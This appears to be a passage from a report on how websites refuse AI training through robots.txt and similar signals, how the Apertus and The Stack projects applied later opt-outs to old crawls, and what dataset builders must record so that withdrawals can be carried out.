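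A site can name a crawler without blocking it. The 18 crawlers include ordinary search crawlers such as Bing's, which is how 149 sites could name one before GPTBot existed. Some sites also name a crawler to let it in. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the robots.txt files of 569 startup websites in October 2026 and found that 98 named GPTBot but only 11 blocked it. Their company sells measurements of how visible websites are in AI answers, and startups mostly want to be found, so little can be inferred about publishers from these figures.

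### Refusals that sites take back

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) followed 40,455 sites that stayed among the 100,000 most popular every month from October 2022 to October 2024. By the end, roughly 8 to 14 percent, depending on popularity, blocked at least one AI crawler by name. But 484 sites had removed a restriction on GPTBot since August 2023. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Stack Exchange. Other removals are harder to explain. The magazine publisher Future removed the restriction from more than ten sites in May 2024, but its chief executive said that August that it had no partnership with OpenAI.

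These reversals can mislead a builder who follows the current-signal rule but checks only GPTBot, because a site that has sold access to OpenAI looks the same as one that never objected. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that Le Monde, the Washington Post and several other newspapers let in OpenAI's crawlers while refusing those of other AI companies. A builder would see those refusals by reading the whole robots.txt file.

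Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also measured late refusals in FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages that Hugging Face selected from Common Crawl. By August 2025, sites had blocked Common Crawl from the pages that supplied more than 20 percent of the text collected before 2024. The sample included only the million most visited sites, which block more often than others, so the share for the whole dataset is probably lower.

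### Who writes the line

Lawenda studied ordinary websites as well as popular ones and distinguished owners' decisions from their suppliers' settings. In October 2026, Lawenda's crawler visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl, and 3,445,751 of them responded. A site counted as opting out if it refused AI training through any of the common signals, such as a robots.txt block on a named AI crawler or a Content-Signal line.

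Lawenda then compared each file with the templates of platforms and hosting companies. A *vendor default* is an opt-out the company writes unless the site's owner changes it, and a *vendor option* is one the owner has to switch on. Lawenda classed files that matched no template as shared if they were identical on several sites, and as individual otherwise.

The opt-out rate ranged from 0.70 percent of German sites to 3.82 percent of Czech sites. Vendor defaults had set 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs, 71 percent of the Slovak ones and 15 to 20 percent of those in the other three countries.

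One shop platform, Shoptet, accounts for most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs. Lawenda examined archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops and found that the line `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` first appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026. A trial shop opened in November already had the training opt-out selected. The line now appears on 60 to 67 percent of Shoptet's Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops, and about 1 percent carry a line that allows every use. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall to 0.84 percent and the Slovak rate to 0.88 percent.

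Few site owners turn on the options their providers offer against AI crawlers. Cloudflare's managed robots.txt appears on at most 2.1 percent of the sites it serves, and 0.19 percent of Squarespace sites use its setting against AI crawlers. Use is higher among people with more at stake, such as professional artists. Liu and colleagues found that 17 percent of the professional artists in their sample who used Squarespace had blocked AI crawlers.

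Lawenda uses the term *delegated consent* for a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users. The term covers permission as well as refusal, since a platform that sets no opt-out leaves its customers' pages open to AI crawlers without asking the customers.

The published rates differ so widely mainly because researchers counted different things on different kinds of sites:

| Study | Sites | What it counts | Result |
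|---|---|---|---|
| *Consent in Crisis* | Sources of three training datasets | Text from sites that fully block at least one AI-related crawler | About 1% in mid-2023, 5–7% in April 2024 |
| Cui and colleagues | 441 very popular sites | Sites that name a crawler linked to language models | 34% in January 2023, 66% in April 2025 |
| Liu and colleagues | 40,455 consistently popular sites | Sites that fully block an AI crawler by name | Roughly 8–14% in October 2024 |
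| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | The million most visited sites | Sites that fully block GPTBot | 10.6% in August–September 2025 |
| Mehri and colleagues | 569 startup sites | Sites that block an AI training crawler from at least one common page | 3.2% in October 2026 |
| Lawenda | 3.4 million sites in five countries | Sites with any recognised opt-out from training | 0.70–3.82% in October 2026 |

### The refusals that Common Crawl lists miss

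Lawenda also tested the lists against 10,000 domains drawn at random from Slovakia's official registry, which publishes every registered name. Of the 7,787 that responded, 4.30 percent opted out, compared with 2.94 percent on the Common Crawl list. The list understated the country's opt-out rate by about a third.

CCBot does not crawl sites that block it, so they seldom appear in Common Crawl's index or in any list made from it. In the random sample, 2.75 percent of the sites missing from the list blocked CCBot, compared with 0.35 percent of those on it. Opt-outs that did not mention CCBot were about equally common in both groups. An audit that starts from such a list will undercount refusals, however carefully it reads the files, because many of the sites that refused are not on the list.

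The bias also affects the findings about who sets the signals. In the random sample, vendor defaults accounted for 30 percent of Slovak opt-outs rather than 71 percent, and individual files accounted for 47 percent. Platforms still matter, but they do not set most opt-outs on the Slovak web as a whole. The share that owners wrote themselves is uncertain, because Lawenda's checks suggest that software also generated many of the individual files.

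This matters especially for people who object late. The news site in the running example is in the March 2021 snapshot but not in crawls made after its block. If the research group checked for objections in January 2025 only among the sites in the latest crawl, it would miss the news site and might conclude that nobody had objected. *Consent in Crisis* avoids this error by starting from the sites in old datasets and looking up each one's later robots.txt.

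Many sites also block AI companies' crawlers but not CCBot, the crawler for Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies those companies. Among sites in Lawenda's study that opted out by blocking named crawlers, 18 percent in Hungary and 53 percent in Poland also blocked CCBot. Cui and colleagues found 1,583 sites, including the academic publisher Elsevier's, that blocked GPTBot completely but gave CCBot full access. Some of these owners may want to support a public archive, but others probably do not know that AI developers train on it.

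### When nobody changed their mind

Refusals appeared on a large share of Shoptet shops within weeks in August and September 2026 because Shoptet changed its template. A builder who compared the shops over that period would be wrong to conclude that thousands of shopkeepers had withdrawn consent. Some owners may have seen the new setting and kept it, but the file does not show which ones.

A domain's owner can also change. The Data Provenance Initiative told its annotators to skip sites that had been sold or shut down since the crawl. After a sale, the current robots.txt reflects the wishes of the new owner, who may have no rights in the articles that a previous owner published there.

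A site may not own its content, even if it has never been sold. Users write the answers on Stack Exchange's sites, including Stack Overflow, and license them to the public under Creative Commons terms. Stack Exchange removed the restriction on GPTBot from its robots.txt file after making a deal with OpenAI, and nothing in the file shows whether any of those users wanted their answers in a model.

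An author may also object but have no way to put the objection in a file. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. They also examined 1,182 artists' websites, more than three quarters of which used one of eight hosting services. Only one of these services let artists edit robots.txt, and only on its paid plan. ArtStation, which hosted a fifth of the sites, gave artists no way to refuse AI crawlers in robots.txt.

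An artist who does control a website still cannot block crawlers from copies of their work on other sites. The artist could mark the image files, but Rasin, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, points out that anyone can strip these marks and that marking does not work for plain text.

Site operators also make mistakes in their robots.txt files. Cui and colleagues found that, of about a hundred sites whose terms forbade AI training, 18 gave full access to all 13 crawlers they checked. Weather.com tried to block GPTBot with `Disallow: *` instead of `Disallow: /`, and a widely used parser treated the line as allowing access.

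### Should such a signal count against old copies?

One reason to count a refusal that a platform wrote by default is that the site's earlier silence meant little. That silence dates from before GPTBot, when many sites' robots.txt files also came from templates. A builder who treats it as permission can hardly dismiss a later refusal on the ground that nobody chose it. Wrongly leaving a page out is also easier to correct than wrongly including it, because the builder can restore the page in the next dataset version but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Many people will also never refuse in any other way, because they depend on platforms to write the file for them.

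The argument against counting a platform's default as a withdrawal of consent is that someone entitled to withdraw consent must decide to do so. Lawenda notes that it is still open in EU law whether such a default counts as the rights holder's decision. In the LAION case, the Hamburg appeal court attributed a picture agency's reservation to the photographer, but the agency was acting under a contract with him. A shop platform has no contract with the photographers whose product pictures its customers upload.

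Obeying every such line also gives platforms and new domain owners power over other people's work. A company that bought the news site's domain could close the site's old articles to training even if the journalists wanted people to use them. A platform could block crawlers to raise the price of a licence it planned to sell. If builders obeyed Shoptet's default, one company's setting could noticeably reduce the amount of Czech and Slovak text available for training.

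These objections show that a new line is poor evidence that someone withdrew consent, but they do less to justify continued use of the old copies. If a builder's only reason for using a page is that nobody had refused, even a platform's refusal removes that reason, and the builder should leave the page out of new datasets. The freelancer's photograph is different because a licence permits its use. If the domain has been sold, the last file from before the sale is better evidence than the current one. When a block disappears, the builder should find out whether the site has opened to everyone or only to a company that paid.

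Platforms could remove much of the doubt by asking their customers. Since July 2025 Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers, so those owners make an explicit decision. But owners who joined earlier were not asked when they signed up, and their pages are more likely to be in old crawls.

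## Applying today's opt-outs to old crawls

Developers who want to honour opt-outs made after collection have to go back and filter old crawls. The developers of Apertus, a family of Swiss open models released in September 2025, did this for crawls dating back to 2013, although the IETF drafts would not have required it. They published their code and data, so others can check what the filter removed and what it missed.

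### How the filter works

Apertus learned mostly from web text that Hugging Face had selected from Common Crawl. FineWeb holds English text, and FineWeb-2 holds text in more than 1,800 languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the filter in these steps:

1. They ranked web domains by how much text each one supplies to FineWeb and FineWeb-2.
2. They took the top million English domains and the top million non-English domains.
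3. They fetched the robots.txt file, as of January 2025, from every domain they could still reach.
4. They checked each file for blocks on eleven AI-related crawlers, including GPTBot, CCBot and Google-Extended, and for blocks on all crawlers.
5. They deleted the blocked text from every snapshot from 2013 to 2024.

The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, calls a dataset compliant only if the crawler obeyed each site's robots.txt file at the time of the crawl and the site still allows AI training now. If a site blocked AI crawlers in 2023 but lifted every block before January 2025, its older pages stay in the dataset.

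Blocking one crawler is enough to count as a refusal, so a site that blocked only ByteDance's crawler is removed from the data, although ByteDance had nothing to do with Apertus. In the team's count of removed English documents, 82 percent came from sites that blocked GPTBot and 64 percent from sites that blocked CCBot. The count is far too small to cover the whole corpus and probably comes from a sample, but it suggests that a filter that checked only GPTBot rules would have missed almost a fifth of the removed documents. Rules that apply to all crawlers matter too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 64.1 percent of the robots.txt files they collected contained only such rules.

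The filter cut FineWeb-Edu, the educational selection from FineWeb, from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion, or about 8 percent. FineWeb-2 shrank from 47 trillion to 45 trillion, about 4 percent, and most of that loss fell on the European languages with the most text. This still left the developers enough text, since they trained on 15 trillion tokens, less than a third of what remained, although their quality filters then cut the pool much further.

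It is less clear how the filter treated sites that block only some of their pages. According to the main text of the Apertus report, the team removed whatever content a robots.txt file blocks, but according to an appendix, it removed a website's content if the site blocked even one crawler. Swiss AI's *robots-txt* (2025), a public collection of the filter's data, lists 488,000 blocked English domains. Deleting nearly half of the million largest English domains would have removed far more than 8 percent of the text, so the list probably includes domains that block only a few pages, and the filter probably worked page by page. Other builders who use the list could exclude too much, because it includes a domain if any of its subdomains blocks an AI crawler. A platform's default setting on a newspaper's online shop could put the whole newspaper on the list.

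### What the filter would do to the news site

Suppose the research group in the running example had used this filter in January 2025. The news site had blocked GPTBot and CCBot seven months earlier, so the group should have deleted the site's 2021 articles, but several ordinary circumstances could have kept them in the data.

The site may be too small to be checked. The datasets in *Consent in Crisis* have about ten million sites in common, so a small local publisher could easily fall outside the top million, and its robots.txt would go unread. But small sites also refuse less often. Newton-Rex (2024), in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, cites Cloudflare figures from July 2024 in which 8.8 percent of the 1,000 most visited sites blocked AI bots, against 2.98 percent of the top million. The filter therefore probably misses fewer refusals than the number of unchecked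 sites suggests. Still, the work of checking more sites hardly justifies the limit, since Lawenda covered 3.4 million domains and collected each site's headers, home-page tags and ai.txt file as well as its robots.txt.

A site's robots.txt file may be unavailable because its server was down. Hernández-Cano and colleagues treat an unavailable file as permission, whereas the robots.txt standard treats a site with a failing server as closed. A site whose firewall blocked the team's request could also be treated as giving permission, even though its owner had taken more trouble than most to keep machines out. A builder could avoid much of this problem by looking up the last robots.txt file that Common Crawl stored for the site.

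If the publisher had moved its site to a new domain in 2023 and let the old one lapse, its block would cover only the new address. The 2021 articles would still be in the archive under the old address, where no opt-out file covers them.

A site may also have refused AI use somewhere other than its robots.txt file. The project *llm bot misconfiguration* found 91 domains whose terms or policies forbid AI use but whose robots.txt files allow AI crawlers. FineWeb had pages from 75 of them. A filter that reads only robots.txt keeps all of those pages.

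Finally, the site may have acted too late. If it had waited until February 2025, its articles would have stayed in Apertus. That is unavoidable for a model already close to training, but the same cut-off is much harder to defend for the next model. CSCS (2026), the Swiss supercomputing centre that hosts the project, announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. According to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the new model's data runs to 28 April 2026, but the team reused the robots.txt list from January 2025. A publisher that first blocked GPTBot in March 2025 was therefore too late for a model that came out sixteen months later. In the image datasets it filtered, the team removed only sources on that list, so pictures from sites it had never checked stayed in.

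A fresh list of opt-outs would have had a limited effect on Apertus 1.5. *Apertus v1.5 8B*, Swiss AI's published description of the smaller model, reports that the team continued training from the Apertus 1.0 weights, adding 4 trillion tokens to the small model and 2 trillion to the large one. New refusals could have changed only the added text. They could have more effect on the next model. Martin Jaggi, a project leader, told the IT company ti8m that a completely new foundation model would follow towards the end of 2026. If the team fetches the files again for that model, it should also look for the signals that have appeared since, such as Content-Signal lines and the shared training token, because a search for blocked crawlers will not find them.

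### The data compliance gap

Developers often worry that honouring opt-outs will make their models worse. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on Apertus, measure this effect in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They define the *data compliance gap* as the difference in performance between two models that differ only in whether their training data include text from sites that have opted out.

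The researchers used FineWeb-Edu unchanged as the non-compliant set. For the compliant set, they removed every document that the January 2025 robots.txt files blocked for any of the listed crawlers. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of each set. Because training from scratch takes a lot of compute, they also continued training a model that had been trained only on compliant text. One version was trained on more compliant text, and the others had blocked text mixed back in. The blocked text came from news, medical, or maths and science sites among the fifty domains that lost the most documents.

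The table shows scores in percent. The models in the first row were trained on 100 billion tokens, and those in the other rows on 1.7 trillion.

| Test | Blocked text used | Model without it | Model with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general-knowledge tests | All of it | 42.8 | 42.5 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | Medical sites | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Claims about public health and science | Medical sites | 44.5 | 46.9 |
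| Reuters-QA (news) | News sites | 65.1 | 64.6 |
| SciQ (school and college science) | Maths and science sites | 90.0 | 90.0 |

The gap in general knowledge is negligible. The compliant model has a small lead, but only because of one test, Winogrande, on which guessing would give a score of 50 percent. Without that test, the compliant model is 0.3 points behind, which is also negligible.

The medical gap seems real but small. Scores on unrelated tests moved by up to about a point, apparently by chance, so a gain of 2.4 points is more convincing than a gain of 1.6. In the shorter version of the experiment, adding medical text did not help on PubMedQA. A medical gap is plausible because nine medical sites, including WebMD and Healthline, held about 10 billion tokens of blocked text, roughly ten times as much as the ten news sites. Fan and colleagues also found that the compliant model trained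 from scratch did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to fool language models.

Fan and colleagues also tested what would happen if the whole news industry opted out. They removed 1,158 news publishers from the compliant set, which cut its tokens by about another 4 percent, and the general-knowledge average was 42.6. Scores on questions about politics and changing facts did not drop either. They think the same facts reach the model through republished articles and other sources. This helps developers who want to comply, but it weakens the position of publishers who hope that refusing will make developers negotiate.

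The main weakness of these experiments is that the models are small. Small models memorise little, so removing a particular source has little effect on them. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 four-option questions from New York Times articles. The model trained on the blocked text answered 28.9 percent correctly and the compliant model 27.5 percent, while random guessing would score 25 percent. A larger model might learn far more from the articles, and removing them would then lower its score more.

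Nobody appears to have published a repeat with larger models. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, but the team did not train an unfiltered version to compare it with. Jaggi told ti8m that fully open models run a few months behind models whose developers release only the weights, but those developers also have more data and years of tuning behind them. The 8 percent loss is also a figure for January 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted a higher share that August, though only on the most visited sites, which suggests that the gap could widen as refusals spread.

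### What other open projects do

Some builders go further than Apertus. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) describes a Polish and English model whose developers monitor robots.txt files, page tags that reserve data-mining rights, and terms of service. If a site reserves its rights after they have collected its text, they remove the text from all future versions of the model. If they apply this policy consistently, they would catch a refusal that appears only in a site's terms. The policy does not change versions they have already released.

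*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a simpler method for a model of European languages, in which the developers remove pages from blacklisted domains. The news site's articles would then stay in the data unless somebody had put the site on the list.

*EngGPT2* (2026) ignores the site's settings and searches the text for signs that a document is under copyright, such as an ISBN or a standard copyright notice. Its filter found at least one sign in 23.74 percent of records, most often signs of news media. Removing every record that the filter scores at 0.3 or higher would cut 18.8 percent of the corpus, but only 1.65 percent of records score 0.5 or higher.

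A content filter can catch a news article that a blog has copied along with its copyright notice, which the Apertus filter cannot do. But it cannot detect a later opt-out, because a 2021 copy of a page has the same words whether or not its owner objected in 2024. A copyright notice is also not an opt-out by itself.

### Objections to filtering in hindsight

Fan and colleagues measured how many copies on other sites survive the filter by looking for documents that shared a run of fifty consecutive tokens with a New York Times page. Such documents made up 0.354 percent of the unfiltered data and 0.267 percent of the filtered data, so roughly three quarters of them survived. Some only quoted the newspaper, but one was a Times article republished on a personal site. Newton-Rex argues that no opt-out scheme can solve the problem of copies on other sites, partly because software that recognises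 content misses altered versions.

That is true of altered versions, but a builder can do much better with exact copies. When removing a site's pages from an old crawl, the builder can first search the rest of the dataset for long matches to them, without asking the owner for the originals. The search would need a high threshold and some checking by hand to spare quotations and articles that several papers took from the same news agency. Synthetic data is harder to deal with. Apertus trained on some instruction data that other models had generated, and no robots.txt check can show what those models were trained on.

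Another objection is that the filter distorts the mix of text, because news publishers opt out more often than hobbyists. Fan and colleagues sorted the documents by topic and format and found that the shares of news articles and of science and technology fell, while the share of personal blogs rose. The changes were small, but they may still affect a model's resistance to false claims, which Fan and colleagues link to newspaper articles. In English, a builder can give the remaining news more weight. In a language with few newspapers, a few opt-outs could remove most of the news text, and the builder would have to license some or do without.

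Dead sites raise the opposite problem, because the filter keeps their text by default. Swiss AI's collection stores about 792,000 robots.txt files, while the two lists together must contain at least a million different domains. If the collection is complete, at least 200,000 domains returned no file, and the team counted all of them as willing. Many of their owners left the web before there were any named AI crawlers to block.

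The best argument for keeping unreachable sites by default is that old crawls may hold the only surviving copy of a closed site, and that deleting every unreachable site would remove much writing that nobody objects to. Builders can still honour opt-outs that owners made before their sites closed. Fan and colleagues used files in the Internet Archive to trace the history of blocks on twenty large sites, and a builder could look up a dead site's last archived file in the same way. If a site closed before its owner opted out, there is no signal, and the builder can only offer a way to ask for removal.

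The filter also doesn't check whether a domain has changed hands. A company that bought the news site's old address and blocked GPTBot would remove the journalists' articles from every snapshot since 2013. If the journalists had set a block themselves, a buyer who deleted it would put the articles back.

A builder can reduce both errors by comparing a domain's archived robots.txt files with its registration date. If the registration is newer than the crawled pages, the builder should ignore the current file and use the last one archived before the registration. This catches domains that someone else registered after they lapsed. It misses direct sales, which usually leave the original registration date unchanged.

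## What a dataset must record so that a withdrawal can be carried out

A builder can compare a page's age with its domain's registration date only if the dataset still holds the page's address and crawl date. Builders often discard such details when cleaning a collection and can seldom reconstruct them later, so they have to decide what to record before any withdrawal.

### One record per item

The table shows the record the research group in the running example would need for the news site's 2021 article. The last column shows what Hugging Face keeps for a real dataset, *The Stack v3*, its 2026 open dataset of code from GitHub. GitHub is a website where programmers publish their work in folders called repositories.

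| What to record | The news article | The Stack v3, full corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | The page's web address | Repository, saved state of the repository, and file path |
| Fetch time | 3 March 2021, to the second | None per item; the whole crawl ended on 7 August 2025 |
| Content hash | One for the page as fetched, one for the cleaned text | One for the file's text |
| Licence, and where it appeared | None for the text; a CC BY notice under the photograph | Names of the licences that software detected, but not where it found them |
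| Signals at collection | A stored copy of robots.txt, with no restrictions | None |
| Near-duplicates | A blog's copy of the article | A group number, and every repository that holds an identical file |
| Datasets that contain the item | Each version and each derived dataset | None |

A *content hash* is a short code computed from a file. Identical files give the same code, and almost any change gives a different one. The group needs one hash from before a page is cleaned and one from after, because cleaning removes menus and adverts and so changes the hash.

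For a photograph, the record needs the address of the image file, the address of the page that showed it, a copy of the licence notice, and the notice's position on the page.

The entry for opt-out signals needs separate values for "found none" and "could not check". The developers of Apertus treated an unavailable robots.txt file as permission, and someone who disagrees can correct that only if the record shows which files were unavailable. Whoever collects the data should also record what they think permits them to use each item, such as a licence or the European text and data mining exception. Without that note, nobody can tell later which withdrawals affect the permission to use it.

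Much of this information exists when the data is collected. Common Crawl's archive files give each page's address, fetch time and hash, so a builder mostly has to keep them. BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, made the first two versions of The Stack. *The Stack v2* includes the time each repository was crawled, but v3 leaves this out.

Croissant, a metadata format from the industry group MLCommons, has standard fields for a dataset's licence and version and each file's checksum. It can also describe the columns of a table, so other people's software could recognise a column of fetch times or consent signals. The dataset's builder still has to create and fill in that column.

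### Where the links break

Deduplication probably interferes most with withdrawals. Builders usually keep one item from each set of near-duplicates, because repeated text adds little to training. Suppose a blog copied the news site's article in April 2021 and the group's software kept the blog's copy. The dataset then holds the article's text but not the news site's address. When the site blocks AI crawlers, a search for its address finds nothing and the text stays in the dataset.

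BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack* reports that roughly 40 percent of the permissively licensed files, those whose licences set few conditions, were exact or near duplicates. For the second version of the dataset, *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) kept the copy from the repository with the most stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and forks (copies made for further work). A programmer's original can therefore be dropped in favour of a popular copy, which stays in the dataset when the programmer opts out. If the kept copy instead belongs to the person who opts out, deleting it removes a file that many other people may have had an equal right to publish.

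Hugging Face's full v3 corpus avoids both problems by keeping every near-duplicate with its group number. The smaller set that most developers will train on has one file per group and no group number, so its users have to look up a file in the full corpus by its hash.

Hugging Face computes each file's hash before replacing names, passwords and email addresses in the training set with placeholders. The hash still identifies the original file, but a user can't reproduce it from the edited text.

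Developers cut long documents into chunks short enough for a model to process, and only the first chunk may show the author's name. Lozhkov and colleagues joined the files of each repository in random order and added the repository's name and file paths to only half of the examples, so that the model would also work without them. In the other half, the text may contain nothing that shows whose code it is.

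Finally, software turns the text into tokens, stores them as numbers and usually packs many documents end to end. A search for the article's words or its hash then finds nothing. The dataset therefore needs an index that records, for each item, the file and the positions where its tokens start and end, so that a developer can skip those tokens in the next training run without tokenising the dataset again.

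Derived datasets need the same care. *EngGPT2* (March 2026) trained its language model on StarcoderData, a cleaned version of The Stack v1.2 that reflects opt-outs only up to 9 February 2023. Anyone who opted out in the following three years was still in the data. By contrast, *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) says BigCode would update its own small derived dataset, a set of code samples with marked personal details, whenever opt-outs removed files from The Stack.

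### An update in seven steps

With these records, the group can process withdrawals as follows:

1. Freeze the published version. Number it, store a checksum for every file and stop editing it.
2. On fixed dates, such as every three months, fetch each site's robots.txt, headers and page tags again, and collect the requests that people have sent. Add the results to each record with their dates, and leave the older entries in place.
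3. Match withdrawals to items by address, then by hash, then by a search for long shared passages. Somebody should look at the near-matches before deleting them.
4. Decide what each signal requires.
5. Build the next version without the removed items, and publish it with the cut-off date for signals.
6. Publish a deletion list of the removed items' identifiers and hashes, and send it to everyone who registered to download the dataset.
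7. Keep the hashes, so that the next crawl does not bring the items back.

The hand check in step 3 matters because software that detects near-duplicates makes mistakes. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a report on The Stack v3, mentions a bug that made v2 discard more files than intended.

The answer in step 4 depends on the type of signal:

- If an owner replaces a Creative Commons licence with a stricter label, removal is a courtesy, and the deletion list should mark it as optional.
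- A European reservation covers the work, so the group also leaves out copies from other sites. It can keep the frozen version in storage for as long as it needs it for mining.
- A robots.txt change that does not count as a reservation is a request about one site. The group applies its own policy, and copies elsewhere can stay.
- A successful erasure request covers every copy the group holds, including frozen versions, but only the person's own data. The group can often cut a passage and keep the rest. The usual one-month deadline rules out waiting for the quarterly date.

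Suppose the group is an EU company that published version 1.0 in January 2025 without checking for later signals, and runs its first update on 1 July 2025. The dataset has five records.

| Record | Fetched | What changed | How the group finds it | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. News article | March 2021 | The site blocked AI crawlers in June 2024, and the resident it quotes objected in June 2025 | Address | Removed |
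| 2. Photograph under CC BY | March 2021 | The page has shown "all rights reserved" since June 2024 | Address | Left out as a courtesy |
| 3. Blog's copy of the article | April 2021 | Nothing on the blog | Passages shared with record 1 | Removed after a check by hand |
| 4. Code file under the MIT licence | May 2022 | The author used the group's opt-out form in May 2025 | Username, then hash | Removed, as the form promises |
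| 5. Recipe page | March 2021 | The domain's owner sold it in 2023, and the buyer blocked crawlers in 2024 | Address | Kept |

If the group had matched by address alone, the article and the resident's words would both have stayed in record 3. Record 5 stays because the last robots.txt file from before the sale allowed crawling.

The deletion list has four entries, and the group marks records 2 and 4 as optional. If the resident's objection succeeds, the group must also edit the frozen copy. It can cut the quotation from records 1 and 3, number the result 1.0.1 and retire 1.0, so that each version number refers to only one set of contents.

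The developer who trained on version 1.0 in April receives the list in July, too late for that training run but two months before releasing the model. The group could have prevented this problem by running step 2 before it published anything.

### How The Stack handled opt-outs

BigCode released The Stack in October 2022 and a month later opened a web tool called "Am I in The Stack?", where programmers could look up their GitHub usernames. *The Stack* (2022) describes the original removal process, in which an objector submitted a username and email address and BigCode marked all of that account's public repositories for removal. Later, objectors filed requests on GitHub itself and could name particular repositories, commits or discussions. Because they were logged in to GitHub, BigCode could check automatically that they owned the account. It also stored valid requests so that the code would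 not return in later versions.

| Version | Requests made before | What BigCode removed |
|---|---|---|
| v1.1 | 15 November 2022 | 138 repositories, after nine requests |
| v1.2 | 9 February 2023 | No repository count; 44 people had opted out when BigCode prepared the training data |
| v2.0.1 | 20 October 2023 | 1,561 repositories of 91 users and organisations |
| v2.1.0 | 9 April 2024 | No count; also repositories that had become private or unreachable |
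| v1.3 | 29 July 2026 | No count; also repositories of accounts no longer on GitHub |

The 1,561 repositories held 22,066 files, only about 3 in every 100,000. According to *SantaCoder* (2023), the first nine objectors owned 299 repositories, but BigCode had already excluded 161 of them because they lacked a permissive licence.

The published cut-off dates for opt-outs are not always reliable. *SantaCoder* gives 31 October 2022 for v1.1. For the second generation's first round, Lozhkov and colleagues give 20 November 2023, a month later than the date in BigCode's changelog. A programmer who opted out between those two conflicting dates can't tell from them which version honoured the request.

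The opt-out process still runs, but irregularly. BigCode planned an update every three months and promised to stop distributing the dataset in its current form if it could no longer maintain it. But the cut-offs for v1.2 and v1.3 were almost three and a half years apart, and in between, users who had agreed to move to the newest first-generation version had nothing newer to move to. In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint on Hugging Face, AverseABFun wrote that a request had waited more than a year without any result. Version 3 also accepts opt-outs, and Hugging Face promises to apply them before each patch release, but in July 2026 the changelog listed only v3.0.

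In v1.3, BigCode treated a vanished account as a withdrawal, while the Apertus filter assumes that a vanished website has not opted out. The difference is partly reasonable. Websites often disappear because someone stopped paying for them, whereas a person who deletes a GitHub account has usually made a decision, though not necessarily one about AI training. However, BigCode may also have dropped abandoned code that nobody objected to sharing.

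Only a repository's owner can opt it out of The Stack. In July 2026 a contributor to NixOS, a Linux-based operating system, started a forum thread titled *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*. They objected to the inclusion of their work but couldn't act for the organisation that owned the repositories. Another contributor wanted the code included, hoping it would make models better at the project's language. A record of who wrote which lines would let BigCode honour both wishes, though removing some lines would break some files. Opt-outs also don't remove copies in other people's repositories, as Hughes and colleagues acknowledge, and Lozhkov and colleagues didn't apply them to the Stack Overflow answers they added to their training data.

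Anyone who downloads The Stack from its official page agrees to replace old copies with the newest usable version and to pass the same terms on. BigCode collects usernames and email addresses to notify people of new versions. The developer arborelia complained, also under the title *Legal issue(s)*, that BigCode's practice fell short of these terms. The tool showed that arborelia's code had been removed from v2.1, but v2.0.1 was still available, and BigCode had trained its StarCoder2 model on v2.0.1. The complaint about the model is weaker, since Lozhkov and colleagues published StarCoder2 in February 2024, before the cut-off for v2.1.0. The complaint about distribution is fair, because BigCode could hardly expect users to give up a version that it was still offering to new users.

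### Keeping old versions for research

BigCode had a reason to leave v2.0.1 online. Researchers need the data behind a published result to check it, and they can't repeat the experiment if each update deletes the previous version.

The builder can close an old version to the public but still let researchers use it to check earlier results. European law lets research organisations keep copies for that purpose. BigCode similarly restricted its 102-terabyte raw collection to the project's stewards, partly so that they could trace licences and sources.

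A builder can also publish file identifiers instead of contents. The Stack v2 does this, and users fetch the files from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. If the archive stops serving a file, every version of the dataset that lists only identifiers loses it at once, but the identifier still shows which file is missing. Version 3 includes the files themselves, which simplifies training but makes withdrawals harder to carry out.

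When an item is withdrawn from a closed version, an empty entry can take its place so that the other items keep their numbers. Hugging Face uses such entries in the full v3 corpus, where 28.3 billion of the 43.9 billion listed files have no contents, mostly because the files were not text or the software could not identify their language. Those entries still include each file's repository and path, but for an erasure request the empty entry should hold only a random identifier.

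The old version of a dataset isn't always needed. Removing 3 files in 100,000 is unlikely to change a model's scores noticeably, and the builder can test this by training a small model on each version. Researchers have a better claim to see the original when much more is removed, as with the Apertus filter, which removed about 8 percent of an English dataset.

### What a comparison of versions reveals

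Anyone who holds two versions of a dataset can compare them to see what was removed. The 138 repositories missing from v1.1 belonged to at most nine people. The public history of a companion dataset, BigCode's *the-stack-metadata* (2023), has an entry from January 2023 for adding the data and one from March for removing the repositories that had opted out. The "Am I in The Stack?" tool makes the comparison easier, because BigCode let anyone enter any username and choose a version.

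The repositories were public, so the comparison mainly reveals who objected, rather than what they wrote. But some objectors told BigCode that their code contained personal information, and strangers could use the list of removals to find it. In the toy example, versions 1.0 and 1.0.1 differ only in the resident's quotation, so the group should keep 1.0.1 in closed storage.

Releasing removals in batches helps a little to hide who opted out, and so does combining opt-outs with other removals, as BigCode did in v1.3. But anyone can check whether an account whose data was removed still exists on GitHub, and if it does, its owner probably opted out.

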